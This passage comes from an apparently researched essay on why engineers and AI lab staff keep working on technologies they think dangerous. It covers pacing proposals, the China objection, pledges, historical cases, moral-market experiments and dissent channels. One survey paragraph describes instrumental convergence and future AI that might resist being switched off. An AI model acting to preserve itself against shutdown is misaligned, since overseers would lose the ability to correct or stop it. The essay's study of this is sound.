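| 6 September | Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns | Nothing definite, though he wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling "as needed" |
| 12 September | Amodei's three steps | Anthropic to admit outside evaluators; Altman said OpenAI would too |
| 29 September | White House accord | Nothing enforceable |
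| 22 November | Pachocki's common limits | Nothing until a lab adopts a limit |
| 4 December | Kaplan's reply | Nothing, beyond an offer to collaborate |

The evaluators are a real concession, because no agreement to slow down can work unless somebody can check it. Anthropic had begun working with some by November. They can report what a company does but cannot stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improving AI. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

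### "The Chinese won't pause"

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the standard objection on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters".

Taken literally, the last remark would justify any risk. In the original two-lab example, losing was worth 40. If losing is worth nothing, so is holding back while the rival races, and racing is the better choice even if it brings a 99% chance of a disaster that destroys both sides. Few people would accept that. The more reasonable version of the objection is that a Chinese lead would be very bad, that China would break an agreement, and that the United States might not find out in time. Amodei shares part of this view, having written that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

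Whether China could win depends on how far behind it is. In late 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were some months behind the best public American ones, and Axios reported in July that such models were closing the gap. American companies also had far more powerful unreleased models, so their true lead may have been longer, although Chinese labs may have had unreleased models too. A lead of some months leaves room for a pause of several weeks, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, unless China also slowed or American chip export controls held it back.

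Chinese officials gave little encouragement. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded to Amodei's essay by accusing American organisations of "fearmongering", and White reports that he said China had no plans to slow down. Guo spoke for the government, and Chinese researchers may think differently. He was also responding to an American executive who wanted to slow down while keeping his country's lead, so his rejection is weak evidence of how China would respond to a proposal that bound both countries equally. At about the same time Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, which gives Chinese leaders their own reason to want it under control.

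In September the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline commits neither side to slowing down, but it suggests that the two governments can agree on some things. Bessent's forecast may prove right, but nobody can know until someone makes the offer, as was true of the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted to offer the Soviet Union in 1949.

The objection also applies much less to the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, which Jacob Coxon complained about when he resigned in September. If those two hold the lead, they could slow down together by a month or two before a Chinese lab caught up.

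### Whether rivals may agree

AI companies that agreed to slow down together might break the law. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to improve their products more slowly could well be one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society argued would lead to unsafe structures. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

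Companies run less legal risk if each sets its own limit, as Pachocki suggested, or if they agree only on testing methods and each decides how fast to go. But a company can drop a limit it adopted alone, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. In early September a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent checks. A request from state politicians does not protect a company from a federal lawsuit. Congress could grant an exemption, and a government that wanted a slowdown could order it directly.

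Legal permission would not make the companies trust each other. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarizes *Racing to Ruin*, a mathematical model of two firms whose progress raises the risk of an event that would permanently end both firms' profits. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that for a slowdown to be stable, the firms must be somewhat open about what they are building and able to see each other as rational and trustworthy. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and signed the July statement.

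### Why frightened people may not act together

Employees can stop working without an agreement between their companies, but pay, loyalty and belief in the mission keep many of them working. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that a group can also fail to act even when nearly everyone in it is willing to.

Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before she does. In a group of 100 researchers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first stops work without waiting for anyone. The second then stops, which prompts the third, and so on until all 100 have stopped. If the second researcher's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still stop, but nobody would follow. An outsider would then see one seemingly eccentric protester instead of a general walkout, even though the group's opinions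 would be almost identical.

A single resignation is therefore poor evidence that everyone else is content. For others to follow, the first person to act must also be visible, and Joseph Rotblat was not, because a cover story hid his reasons for leaving. Coxon announced his reasons publicly, and two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of his account, but neither resigned with him.

The July statement made private worry easier to see. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that people know something and know that others know it too. But a signature doesn't show what it would take for a person to stop work. One signer might stop if fifty colleagues did, while another might stop only if every rival lab and China stopped too, however many colleagues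 did.

A conditional pledge could help people of the first kind. In May 2026, two months before the statement, a proposal for a conditional work stoppage applied the idea to AI. Staff would promise to stop work if enough others made the same promise, so nobody would have to go second. In the altered group, each of the 100 researchers is willing to stop if the other 99 do. Without coordination, only one of them would stop, but an organiser who collected their promises in private could discover that all of them were willing and start the stoppage with everyone at once.

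Real pledges are harder to organise. Someone must hold the list, check that the names are genuine and keep it from employers until the condition is met. The organisers of the July statement verified their signatories, but those people wanted their support to be public. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, its staff had more reason to worry about a leak. Employees with unvested shares would risk a lot of money, and an employee on a work visa who lost her job might have about two months to find another sponsor. American labour law also protects strikes over pay and conditions much more clearly than strikes over what a company makes, and it does not cover managers.

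Where the signers work matters more than how many there are. If most of them are at the most cautious company, a stoppage would hold that company back and help the others, so the pledge would need a minimum number of signers at each leading lab. It would also have to define which work stops. Security staff and people who monitor running models should probably keep working while pretraining researchers stop, but much other work is hard to classify. Someone must also decide when work resumes, or the stoppage will end when the least committed members lose patience.

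Even people who signed in good faith might not follow through. OpenAI's staff made a similar threat in November 2023, and it worked in less than a week, but Microsoft had offered them jobs and their chief executive wanted them to succeed. People who stopped work to slow AI would have neither advantage.

Their bargaining power may also be shrinking. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent days to one human day, people supply about a quarter of the working days in its research. The agents still depend on researchers to direct them and check their work, so a walkout would hurt the company far more than that fraction implies. But the labs are trying to automate those tasks too, so a pledge that takes two years to gather enough signatures may stop much less work than one that takes two months.

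## What the cases share, and what experiments and surveys add

The scientists at Los Alamos kept building a bomb after Germany, the rival they feared, had surrendered, while the biologists of 1974 postponed promising experiments that no government had forbidden. These groups differed in so many ways that comparing them can suggest why people stop but cannot prove it. In behavioral experiments, researchers can change one factor at a time, but most participants are students deciding about small sums of money.

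### The cases side by side

| Case | Was the rival racing? | Secrecy | Cost of leaving or refusing | What staff had said | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Not after June 1942 | Extreme | Suspicion of spying, enforced silence | Germany must not get it first | Nearly all stayed; Rotblat left | The bombing of Japan, then an arms race |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Yes, but years from success | High | Low for senior physicists | Advisers condemned the weapon | Bethe and Fermi joined; Feynman declined | Both countries had it by 1955 |
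| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Not at the pace feared | High | Loss of clearance and career | Ellsberg wanted to prevent nuclear war | Analysts kept working | The US settled on 1,000 ICBMs |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1972–92 | No | Extreme | Potentially severe | Little on record | Most stayed; a few defected | The programme outlived the Soviet Union |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Only for discoveries | Low | A delay | Some experiments might be dangerous | Observed a seven-month halt | Research resumed under safety rules |
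| Mirror life, from 2024 | No known rival | Low | A distant goal | Some had hoped to build mirror cells | Gave up the goal and warned others | No binding ban |
| Star Wars, 1985–87 | The Soviet missiles were real | Low at universities | Low for professors, high for weapons staff | The shield was dangerous | Thousands refused the money; others applied | Research went on, but nobody built the shield |
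| Project Maven, 2018 | Other companies wanted the work | Most Google staff did not know | Low for scarce engineers | Google should stay out of war | About 4,000 protested; a dozen resigned | Google left and others took over |
| OpenAI, 2018–26 | Yes | High | Shares at risk until 2024; loss of access | The company would help a careful rival | Most backed Altman; many safety staff left | The promise is missing from the 2026 principles |
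| Anthropic, 2021–26 | Yes | High | Pay and influence | The company would pause if necessary | Most stayed; Coxon resigned | The promise now depends on competitors |
| Staff call to pace AI, 2026 | Yes | High | Pay, access, sometimes a visa | The world needs a way to slow AI | Signed and kept working | Proposals, but no binding limit |

People remember races that ended badly and refusals that made the news, so these cases cannot show how often technical staff stay or leave. But in these cases most staff stayed, both when a rival really was racing and when that belief was mistaken, which is evidence against the idea that people take part only when the rival is real.

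Secrecy helped people go on believing in all three mistaken races, because it kept staff from seeing the best evidence or from discussing it. But secrecy explains how those races began better than why they continued, since neither the atomic bomb project nor the missile build-up stopped once the truth was public.

Both groups of biologists worked in the open, had other research to turn to and did not fear a dangerous rival. Because both groups had all three advantages, nobody can tell from the table which mattered most. The Star Wars boycott allows a cleaner comparison, because physicists at universities and at weapons laboratories faced the same programme and Soviet rival. Professors pledged to refuse the money, while laboratory scientists, who had more to lose, only wrote to Congress. The laboratory scientists had also chosen weapons work, but what they stood to lose by refusing probably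 explains much of the difference.

What people stood to lose by refusing does not explain every case. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos although a security file wrongly described him as a spy, and Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers although he risked most of his family's wealth. Hans Bethe worked on the hydrogen bomb although he could have stayed away as safely as Richard Feynman did. Some of the safety researchers who gave up on OpenAI could afford to leave the race, but joined or founded other AI companies.

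People's earlier statements predicted their actions poorly, unless they had named conditions. Bethe and Enrico Fermi had both opposed the hydrogen bomb conditionally, so their later work on it was less of a reversal than their moral language suggests. Anthropic's promise to pause is an exception, because the company named detailed conditions but still withdrew the promise.

Of these cases, only the 1974 halt stopped work that researchers were ready to do. Others carried on with Star Wars research and Project Maven after thousands of people objected. So "someone else will do it" is often true, at least of organisations. Economists have tested how people behave when they believe it.

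### Mice, money and the chance of making a difference

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which people could earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that 45.9% of those who decided alone would do it for €10, compared with 75.9% in a market, where the mouse died if a buyer and a seller made a deal.

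This famous result is weak evidence about the replacement excuse, because each trader could make only one deal, so in every pair at least one person could have reduced the number of deaths by refusing. The traders also had several rounds, while people deciding alone chose once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020), both groups decided repeatedly, and the difference between them disappeared. Ziegler and colleagues also gave both groups several rounds, using charitable donations instead of mice, and still found a difference. Over four rounds, 59% of people deciding alone cancelled at least one donation in exchange for its value or less, compared with 89% of traders.

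Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse more directly. They offered 252 people, mainly students, €10 each to agree to have mice killed. Of these, 124 decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose, and if anyone accepted, all eight of the group's mice were killed. In the groups, 58.6% of people took the money, compared with 46.0% of those who decided alone, and every group lost its mice. If deciding in a group made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have gassed, but participants learned this only afterwards.

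The economists explain the difference with a simple rule. Let *c* be how much a person minds the death of the eight mice, measured so that €10 is worth 1. Let *p* be the chance, in her opinion, that the other seven all refuse. If she refuses as well, she gives up €10 and saves the mice with probability *p*. She therefore takes the money if

c × p ≤ 1

Someone who would need €50 to kill the mice by herself has a *c* of 5. She refuses when she decides alone, but in a group she takes the money if she thinks *p* is 20% or less. Each person who reasons this way lowers the actual chance that the others' refusals will make a difference, so even people who care a great deal may take the money.

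The participants' answers fit this rule fairly well. Those who thought they were unlikely to make a difference were much more likely to take the money. From these answers, Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had decided alone. The estimate depends on assumptions about how moral reluctance varies, but it suggests that the simple comparison of 46.0% with 58.6% understates the effect. Even among those certain that their choice could not save the mice, 17.9% turned down the money.

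The same economists then ran a version with 481 people and a charity for children with cancer. Someone deciding alone could keep €10 or give the charity €15. In a group of eight, the charity received €120 only if all eight gave up their €10. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When the experimenters had participants choose again without warning, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups but by less than one point among people deciding alone.

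In a third arrangement, group members chose in turn and knew what earlier members had done. Overall, 72.1% kept the money, and once one member had kept it, about 95% of those who chose later did too. Among those who chose first, 43.3% kept the money in the first round and 76.7% did in the second, after most groups had lost the donation.

These people were mostly right that refusing would achieve nothing, and they weighed the effects of their own acts by probability, as Derek Parfit recommended in 1988. So they were not simply making excuses. They even overestimated their influence. Because 58.3% kept the money, the chance that seven randomly chosen others would all give it up was about 0.2%. More accurate beliefs would have made them more selfish. Telling people the truth about their colleagues may therefore not help if most of those colleagues will carry on.

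### Markets where anyone can take your place

Ziegler and colleagues put five buyers and five sellers in each market. Every trade earned its two parties some money and cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The gains shrank as trading went on, until a buyer and seller had only 20 cents to share. In one market each person could trade once. In another each could trade three times, so when someone held back, fewer trades were possible. The last market had no personal limit, and any trader could take up the trades that others declined.

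Under each set of rules, a hundred people traded in ten separate markets of ten. In the two kinds of restricted market, they made 75.5% and 78.3% of the trades that completely selfish people would make. In the unrestricted markets, they made 99%. There, 83% of participants tried to trade on terms that gave the two parties almost nothing, compared with 16% and 32% in the restricted markets.

A few ruthless traders could have produced this result by themselves, since they could take every deal. To check, the economists formed markets only from people whose concern for the donations was close to average, and these markets still reached 99.8%. In the original unrestricted market, even among the half of participants who had valued the donations more when deciding alone, 72% were active in the worst trades.

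In another test, the experimenters changed what participants expected others to do. Before one of the later trades, they showed some participants an earlier session in which many people had been active at that point, and showed others a session in which nobody had. Among the 100 people on the side that moved first, 70% of those who had seen the busy session tried to trade, compared with 44% of those who had seen the quiet one. This is good evidence that people trade because they expect others to, but weaker evidence about their reasons. When the economists asked participants how likely they were to make a difference, the answers did not match their estimates of how many others would trade, and did not predict their own trading in the same way.

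In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues also report that these markets left people too pessimistic about each other's morals. Participants saw relentless trading and underestimated how many people disliked it but thought they could not prevent it. Staff at rival AI companies could make the same mistake, each taking the others' speed as proof that they do not care.

### The excuse in everyday choices

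Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, studied the excuse outside the laboratory. They surveyed 2,414 people chosen to represent the German population and analysed the answers of 2,369. Each person chose between a cheap flight and a more expensive train journey from Munich to Paris, between apples from New Zealand and from Germany, and between an ordinary and an organic cotton T-shirt. The cheaper choice always caused more carbon emissions. For one in five people, the researchers carried out one of the choices, either paying the person the price difference or paying a climate charity to cut emissions.

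One group received no extra information. A second read neutral facts, for example that seats were still available. A third read the same facts plus a replacement excuse, for example that the plane would fly anyway and somebody else might take the seat. The last group read that the seat might stay empty, which Danzer and Holzmann call a waste excuse.

| Increase in selfish choices, compared with no information | Flight | Ordinary T-shirt | New Zealand apples |
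|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement excuse | 5.5 points | 5.4 points (weak evidence) | No clear effect |
| Waste excuse | 12.1 points | 11.5 points | 7.9 points |

The neutral facts alone had no clear effect. These results are preliminary, and the groups differed somewhat in education and politics, though the analysis adjusts for this. The five-point effect is modest, but it came from reading a single sentence. The waste excuse worked better, perhaps because it made the selfish choice sound useful. It resembles Andrei Sakharov's feeling that he had to work hard so that the sacrifices already made for the Soviet bomb would not be in vain. The argument that computers should not stand idle may be similarly persuasive at a company that has already spent billions on them.

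### Why the findings on norms conflict

If disapproval could stop people from using the replacement excuse, a profession might restrain its members by agreeing that some work is wrong. Bartling and Özdemir (2017) concluded in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* that people do not use the excuse when a social norm marks the selfish act as immoral, but do use it when no such norm exists. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) is more cautious, describing the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit use of the excuse.

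Ziegler and colleagues found that a norm against a trade did not stop people from making it. They paid participants to guess how others would judge someone who cancelled a €1.50 donation in exchange for €1. On average, participants expected others to call it somewhat inappropriate at best, and this expectation was about equally strong in all three markets. Those in the unrestricted market still made nearly all the possible trades.

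One reason for the conflict is that "norm" can mean what people approve of or what they expect others to do. In the unrestricted market, people disapproved of trading but could see everyone around them doing it. Danzer and Holzmann measured both kinds of norm. With the replacement excuse, people's estimates of how many others would choose the flight rose by 3.7 points. The excuse also raised the ordinary T-shirt's acceptability rating by 0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, but the neutral facts alone raised it by 0.15, so the excuse may have done little to change what people approved of.

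Norms also vary in strength. "Somewhat inappropriate" is mild disapproval, and a firmer norm might have survived in the same market. The two sets of findings could both be right if disapproval restrains people until they see many others ignoring it. Ziegler and colleagues did not vary the strength of the norm, so this is only a plausible guess. It fits both the halt of 1974, when biologists could reasonably believe that their colleagues were complying, and Google's decision to drop its ban on weapons work after competitors had taken up military AI.

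### From ten euros to a career

A researcher with rare skills resembles a trader in the market where traders were limited to three trades each, because nobody else can fully replace the work she withholds. A company is more like a trader in the unrestricted market, since a rival can take a contract it declines. The experiments therefore give more reason to expect the replacement excuse from executives than from leading researchers. But a researcher may adopt her employer's excuse and reason that her own part makes no difference because another lab would build the system anyway.

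In the mouse experiment, one refusal achieved nothing unless seven other people refused too. But when a good engineer leaves a laboratory, her departure usually delays something even if all her colleagues stay, much as each of Jonathan Glover's bandits takes a little food from the village. The students' reasoning therefore excuses her less than it excused them.

Other differences could weaken restraint. Selfishness in the charity groups increased after one disappointing round, while someone who has worked on a weapon for five years has seen her colleagues carry on hundreds of times. She also has a salary, friends and a reputation to protect, and the €10 experiments didn't test the effect of those. But the harm she fears may be enormous, so by the economists' rule even a small chance of preventing it could outweigh her pay.

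Experts also choose where they work. Ziegler and colleagues cite work by Schneider, Brun and Weber, who found that morally questionable tasks came to pay more and that workers with fewer moral objections tended to take them. If the same happens at AI companies, some of the people most troubled by the work never apply. A company's staff may then seem untroubled because of who joined, even if working there changed nobody's mind.

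The most hopeful difference is that colleagues can talk to each other, whereas the students had to guess what seven strangers would do. Paul Berg could ask the other leading biologists before he called for a halt, and people at an AI company can find out who else is worried if they dare to ask.

### Learning to leave ethics to others

Some engineers may lose interest in ethical questions before their first job. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed more than 300 engineering students at four American colleges. She repeatedly asked them how important they considered their professional and ethical responsibilities, social consciousness, and understanding the consequences of technology and how people use machines. Their concern for public welfare declined significantly during their degrees. Students whose programmes put more emphasis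 on ethical and social issues tended to care more about them.

Engineering courses may not have caused the decline, since students also grow older and begin to look for work during a degree. Questionnaire ratings of the importance of ethics are only a rough guide to whether someone would refuse a job. Many AI researchers have doctorates in computer science or mathematics, where training may have different effects. But Cech's study suggests that an employer cannot assume technical training has prepared its staff to question the purpose of their work.

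Mathematicians have their own version of this detachment. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a course that asks students whether they have heard anyone defend harmful work with the words "I just do the mathematics". The course connects this to Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which ordinary people gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Milgram wrote that an obedient person "comes to view himself as the instrument for carrying out another person's wishes". Albert Bandura called this excuse displacement of responsibility, because the person claims that somebody else is responsible for the harm. It differs from the replacement excuse, which is that the harm would have happened anyway.

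Milgram's participants had an authority standing beside them and little time to think. Senior researchers have years to think and often choose their own problems, so they have less reason to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. The comparison fits junior staff better, especially where compartmentalisation hides the purpose of their work. Yet Rotblat saw the same detachment in most of his colleagues at Los Alamos, who included some of the most independent thinkers in physics.

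### What AI researchers believe

All this assumes that the people building AI think it is dangerous, and many do not. In the largest older survey, now mainly of historical interest, the research group AI Impacts contacted thousands of researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference. About 40% of those who answered put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. The median forecast for when AI would exceed human performance was 2061.

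For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, two-thirds of them academics. Just over three-quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought that people generally overstate those risks. Field also asked when the world should build AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

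| When to build it | All experts | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as possible | 23% | 36% | 0% |
| Soon, but not as fast as possible | 28% | 29% | 25% |
| Eventually, but not soon | 42% | 29% | 75% |
| Never | 7% | 7% | 0% |

Only 18 of the respondents worked in industry and 10 in safety, so those columns are rough. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The answers date from before 2025, when only 27% of respondents thought existing methods could produce such an AI. The engineers and scientists who signed the July 2026 statement took automated AI research much more seriously, but they chose to sign, so the number of signatures does not show what the average researcher thinks.

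Field found that the experts fell into two broad groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved and those who saw future AI as an agent that might resist. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea, from research on AI safety, that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The people least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with this research. Ignorance may make people complacent, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject.

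For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identify four main difficulties people have in making sense of AI, one of which is assigning responsibility for its effects on society. They list whether to slow AI down or speed it up among the main debates. They also find that people tend to fall back on familiar framings, which makes it hard to promote more nuanced positions. The interviews were few and took place before the events of 2026, so they cannot show how common any view is today.

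Field's survey suggests that some people in the AI race are not acting against their stated ethics, because they think the danger is small or remote. Others believe it is serious and keep working. Jacob Coxon described a similar division between his colleagues at OpenAI and at Anthropic. Better evidence about the risks might change what the first group does. The second group already believes the danger is serious, and Field did not ask what would make them stop.

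## What organisations can do to support restraint

Someone who thinks her work is dangerous may carry on because of her pay, because her managers punish objections, or because she believes in a rival she cannot check on. Her employer has some control over all three. Nuclear regulators, space agencies and oil companies have tried measures to help staff object or stop work, with mixed results. But those measures were mostly meant to prevent accidents, and an organisation in a race also worries that holding back will help its rival.

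### Codes, checklists and stories

An ethics code is meant to counter the habit of leaving ethics to other people. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, adopted one in 1972 and updated it in 2018. That year, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the new code on 63 students and 105 professional developers.

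In one experiment, participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer, then chose what to do in eleven dilemmas. About half read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The rest read that its culture was based on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version of the code. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the decisions, among either students or professionals.

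One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that cut pollution only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. Among the students, none of the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen case would write it, compared with 12 of the other 44.

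The groups were small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected, and the comparison group had also read about ethical standards. Students who knew about the Volkswagen case may already have been more careful people. Still, the experiment gives a company little reason to expect much from a code alone, and some reason to try teaching with real cases.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar inside a technology company. In 2023 the researchers sat in on fifteen meetings and working sessions and interviewed staff about "responsible AI", the company's effort to make its products fair and safe. A governance team had written templates and training modules, but most data scientists ignored them. One developer said she would use the templates only if the company made her. Another team filled them in after finishing its work,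 to show clients that it had complied.

The researchers then used AI to write short, surprising stories about harm from the kind of system each person worked on. In one, software that schedules lift repairs by how often people use each lift neglects the one a disabled employee depends on. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. But the test did not measure whether anyone later delayed or refused a project.

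Noticing a problem does little good if staff have no time to deal with it. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners about bias. Many described weak enforcement of ethical standards and pressure to put speed first, and several wanted outside rules as a safeguard. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and both studies concern everyday harms rather than catastrophes. Still, the studies suggest that training works best when staff also have the authority to act on what they find.

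### A regulator that lets its own staff object

A dissent channel gives staff a formal way to object to a technical decision and get a reasoned answer. It is meant for staff who would otherwise keep quiet because they expect managers to ignore or punish them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has run one for decades and has published an unusual amount about how well it works.

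*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) describes two formal ways for employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to disagree. They can file a "non-concurrence" on a draft before managers approve it, or a "differing professional opinion" on an established position. A panel of at least three people, including one from the employee's list of candidates, then studies that opinion and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal the decision to the head of the NRC's staff.

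NRC (2014) reported that staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004 and that managers had issued 24 decisions. Twelve of the filers still worked at the NRC, and nine of them answered a survey. All nine said managers had heard their views, seven thought the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. These results are encouraging, but the survey did not include anyone who had left in frustration.

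People who filed non-concurrences gave a much worse account. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three-quarters of them said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting. In the same survey, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought they had missed promotions because they objected. Only 32% said managers had fully considered their views.

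The NRC later studied reprisals, releasing the results in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In 2010 its inspector general had confirmed that several people received lower ratings immediately after objecting, but could not establish that the objections were the reason. According to the study, fear of reprisal can silence people whether or not it is justified. In 2015, 77% of staff thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC, compared with 45% in 1998. Yet about a third believed that using the formal routes harmed people's careers, and about half didn't know whether it did.

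A formal objection can reveal flaws in a decision without persuading reviewers to oppose it, as a case from 2017 shows. After an emergency generator exploded at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, the NRC allowed one reactor to run for up to 62 days with only one of its two emergency generators, although the licence allowed ten. Troy Pruett, who oversaw the NRC's inspectors in the region, filed two formal objections, known as differing professional opinions. The panel that reviewed them found that the NRC had not independently checked the owner's risk calculations, that its own guidance set a limit of 14 days, and that it had refused a very similar request from another plant. A majority of the panel still supported the approvals.

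In *NRC's Decision Making*, Lochbaum (2017), a critic of the agency, could not understand how the panel found so many reasons to agree with Pruett and then ruled against him. He notes that managers had chosen three of the four panel members. The outcome does not prove bias, because a panel can find that an approval was badly documented and still think the reactor was safe enough. But objectors would have more reason to trust a panel if managers did not choose most of its members. The process did at least put the decision's weaknesses on the public record, where Lochbaum could criticise them.

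Dissent channels seldom lead to visible policy changes. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of these channels at six American agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports few public success stories and widespread fear of retaliation, though some users said that nobody had retaliated against them.

Slow answers are another weakness, especially in a race. The NRC used to take 59 working days over a non-concurrence, and aimed to settle a differing professional opinion in 135 but sometimes missed that target. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), in March it set new targets of 11 to 15 days for non-concurrences and 11 to 21 for differing professional opinions. Staff who review an objection now work on nothing else until they finish, and the agency uses a screening tool to assign more resources to objections that matter more for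 safety. Two trials took an average of 7.5 days. A lab could accept a delay of that length to a training run, though a reviewer with two weeks may miss a problem that one with six months would find.

### The night before Challenger

Engineers may also have every chance to speak and still be overruled because of what managers require them to prove. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard detailed testimony about such a case.

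On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that the rubber rings in the boosters' joints would be too stiff in the cold to seal in time. On a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, advised NASA not to launch if the seals would be colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

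George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by this recommendation, but he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

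Thiokol had to show before other launches that its boosters were ready, but that evening its engineers felt they had to show that the boosters would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund testified. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that they could not have proved that all the joints would fail, because five of them held the next day.

The managers were not obviously reckless, because the engineers' data were incomplete and a booster launched at 75°F had also leaked some soot past a seal. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion that ended in a judgement call. When the evidence is uncertain, the side that has to prove its case usually loses, so an organisation can protect itself by deciding in advance that anyone who wants to go ahead must show that doing so is safe.

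Boisjoly believed that managers had the right to overrule him and felt he had done all he could. The people who gave final approval for the launch never learned that Thiokol's engineers still opposed it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted with concern that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference. A rule sending any unresolved safety objection straight to the person with the final say would not have depended on Boisjoly's persistence or his managers' willingness to pass on the objection.

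### Permission to stop the job

Companies in many hazardous industries give workers stop-work authority. This allows any employee to halt a task that appears immediately dangerous, according to Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*. The employer should then investigate, fix any hazard before work resumes, and thank the person who stopped the job. Workers who see a danger can therefore act without waiting for permission from a manager with a deadline.

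Workers do stop jobs, though often without calling it a safety decision. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a study in which a researcher spent three months at a water company and rode along with six repair crews. The crews often stopped, usually by handing the job to another crew with better equipment or more suitable skills. This was easy because they thought of it as finding the best way to do the job. Written procedures sometimes made a crew consider stopping but rarely led it to do so, because the next crew would have faced the same procedure.

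Havinga and colleagues conclude that companies should give workers another way to finish the job, one they can arrange themselves. They doubt that policies and assertiveness training are the best support. Assertiveness training has made people in aviation more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but the broader programmes that include it have not been shown to improve safety. The study covers one company and mostly routine repairs, so it provides little evidence about stopping a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

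Workers who fear for their jobs can be reluctant to use a right they formally have. Australian Unions' *Beneath the surface* (2026) reports a survey of 501 offshore oil and gas workers in early 2025. A quarter said that managers pressed workers not to raise safety issues, compared with 16% in an earlier survey of Australian workers in general. Seventy-two per cent worried that raising such issues could harm their job security, compared with 42% in the earlier survey. Unions ran the survey while campaigning for stronger laws, and workers chose whether to answer, so these figures may be too high.

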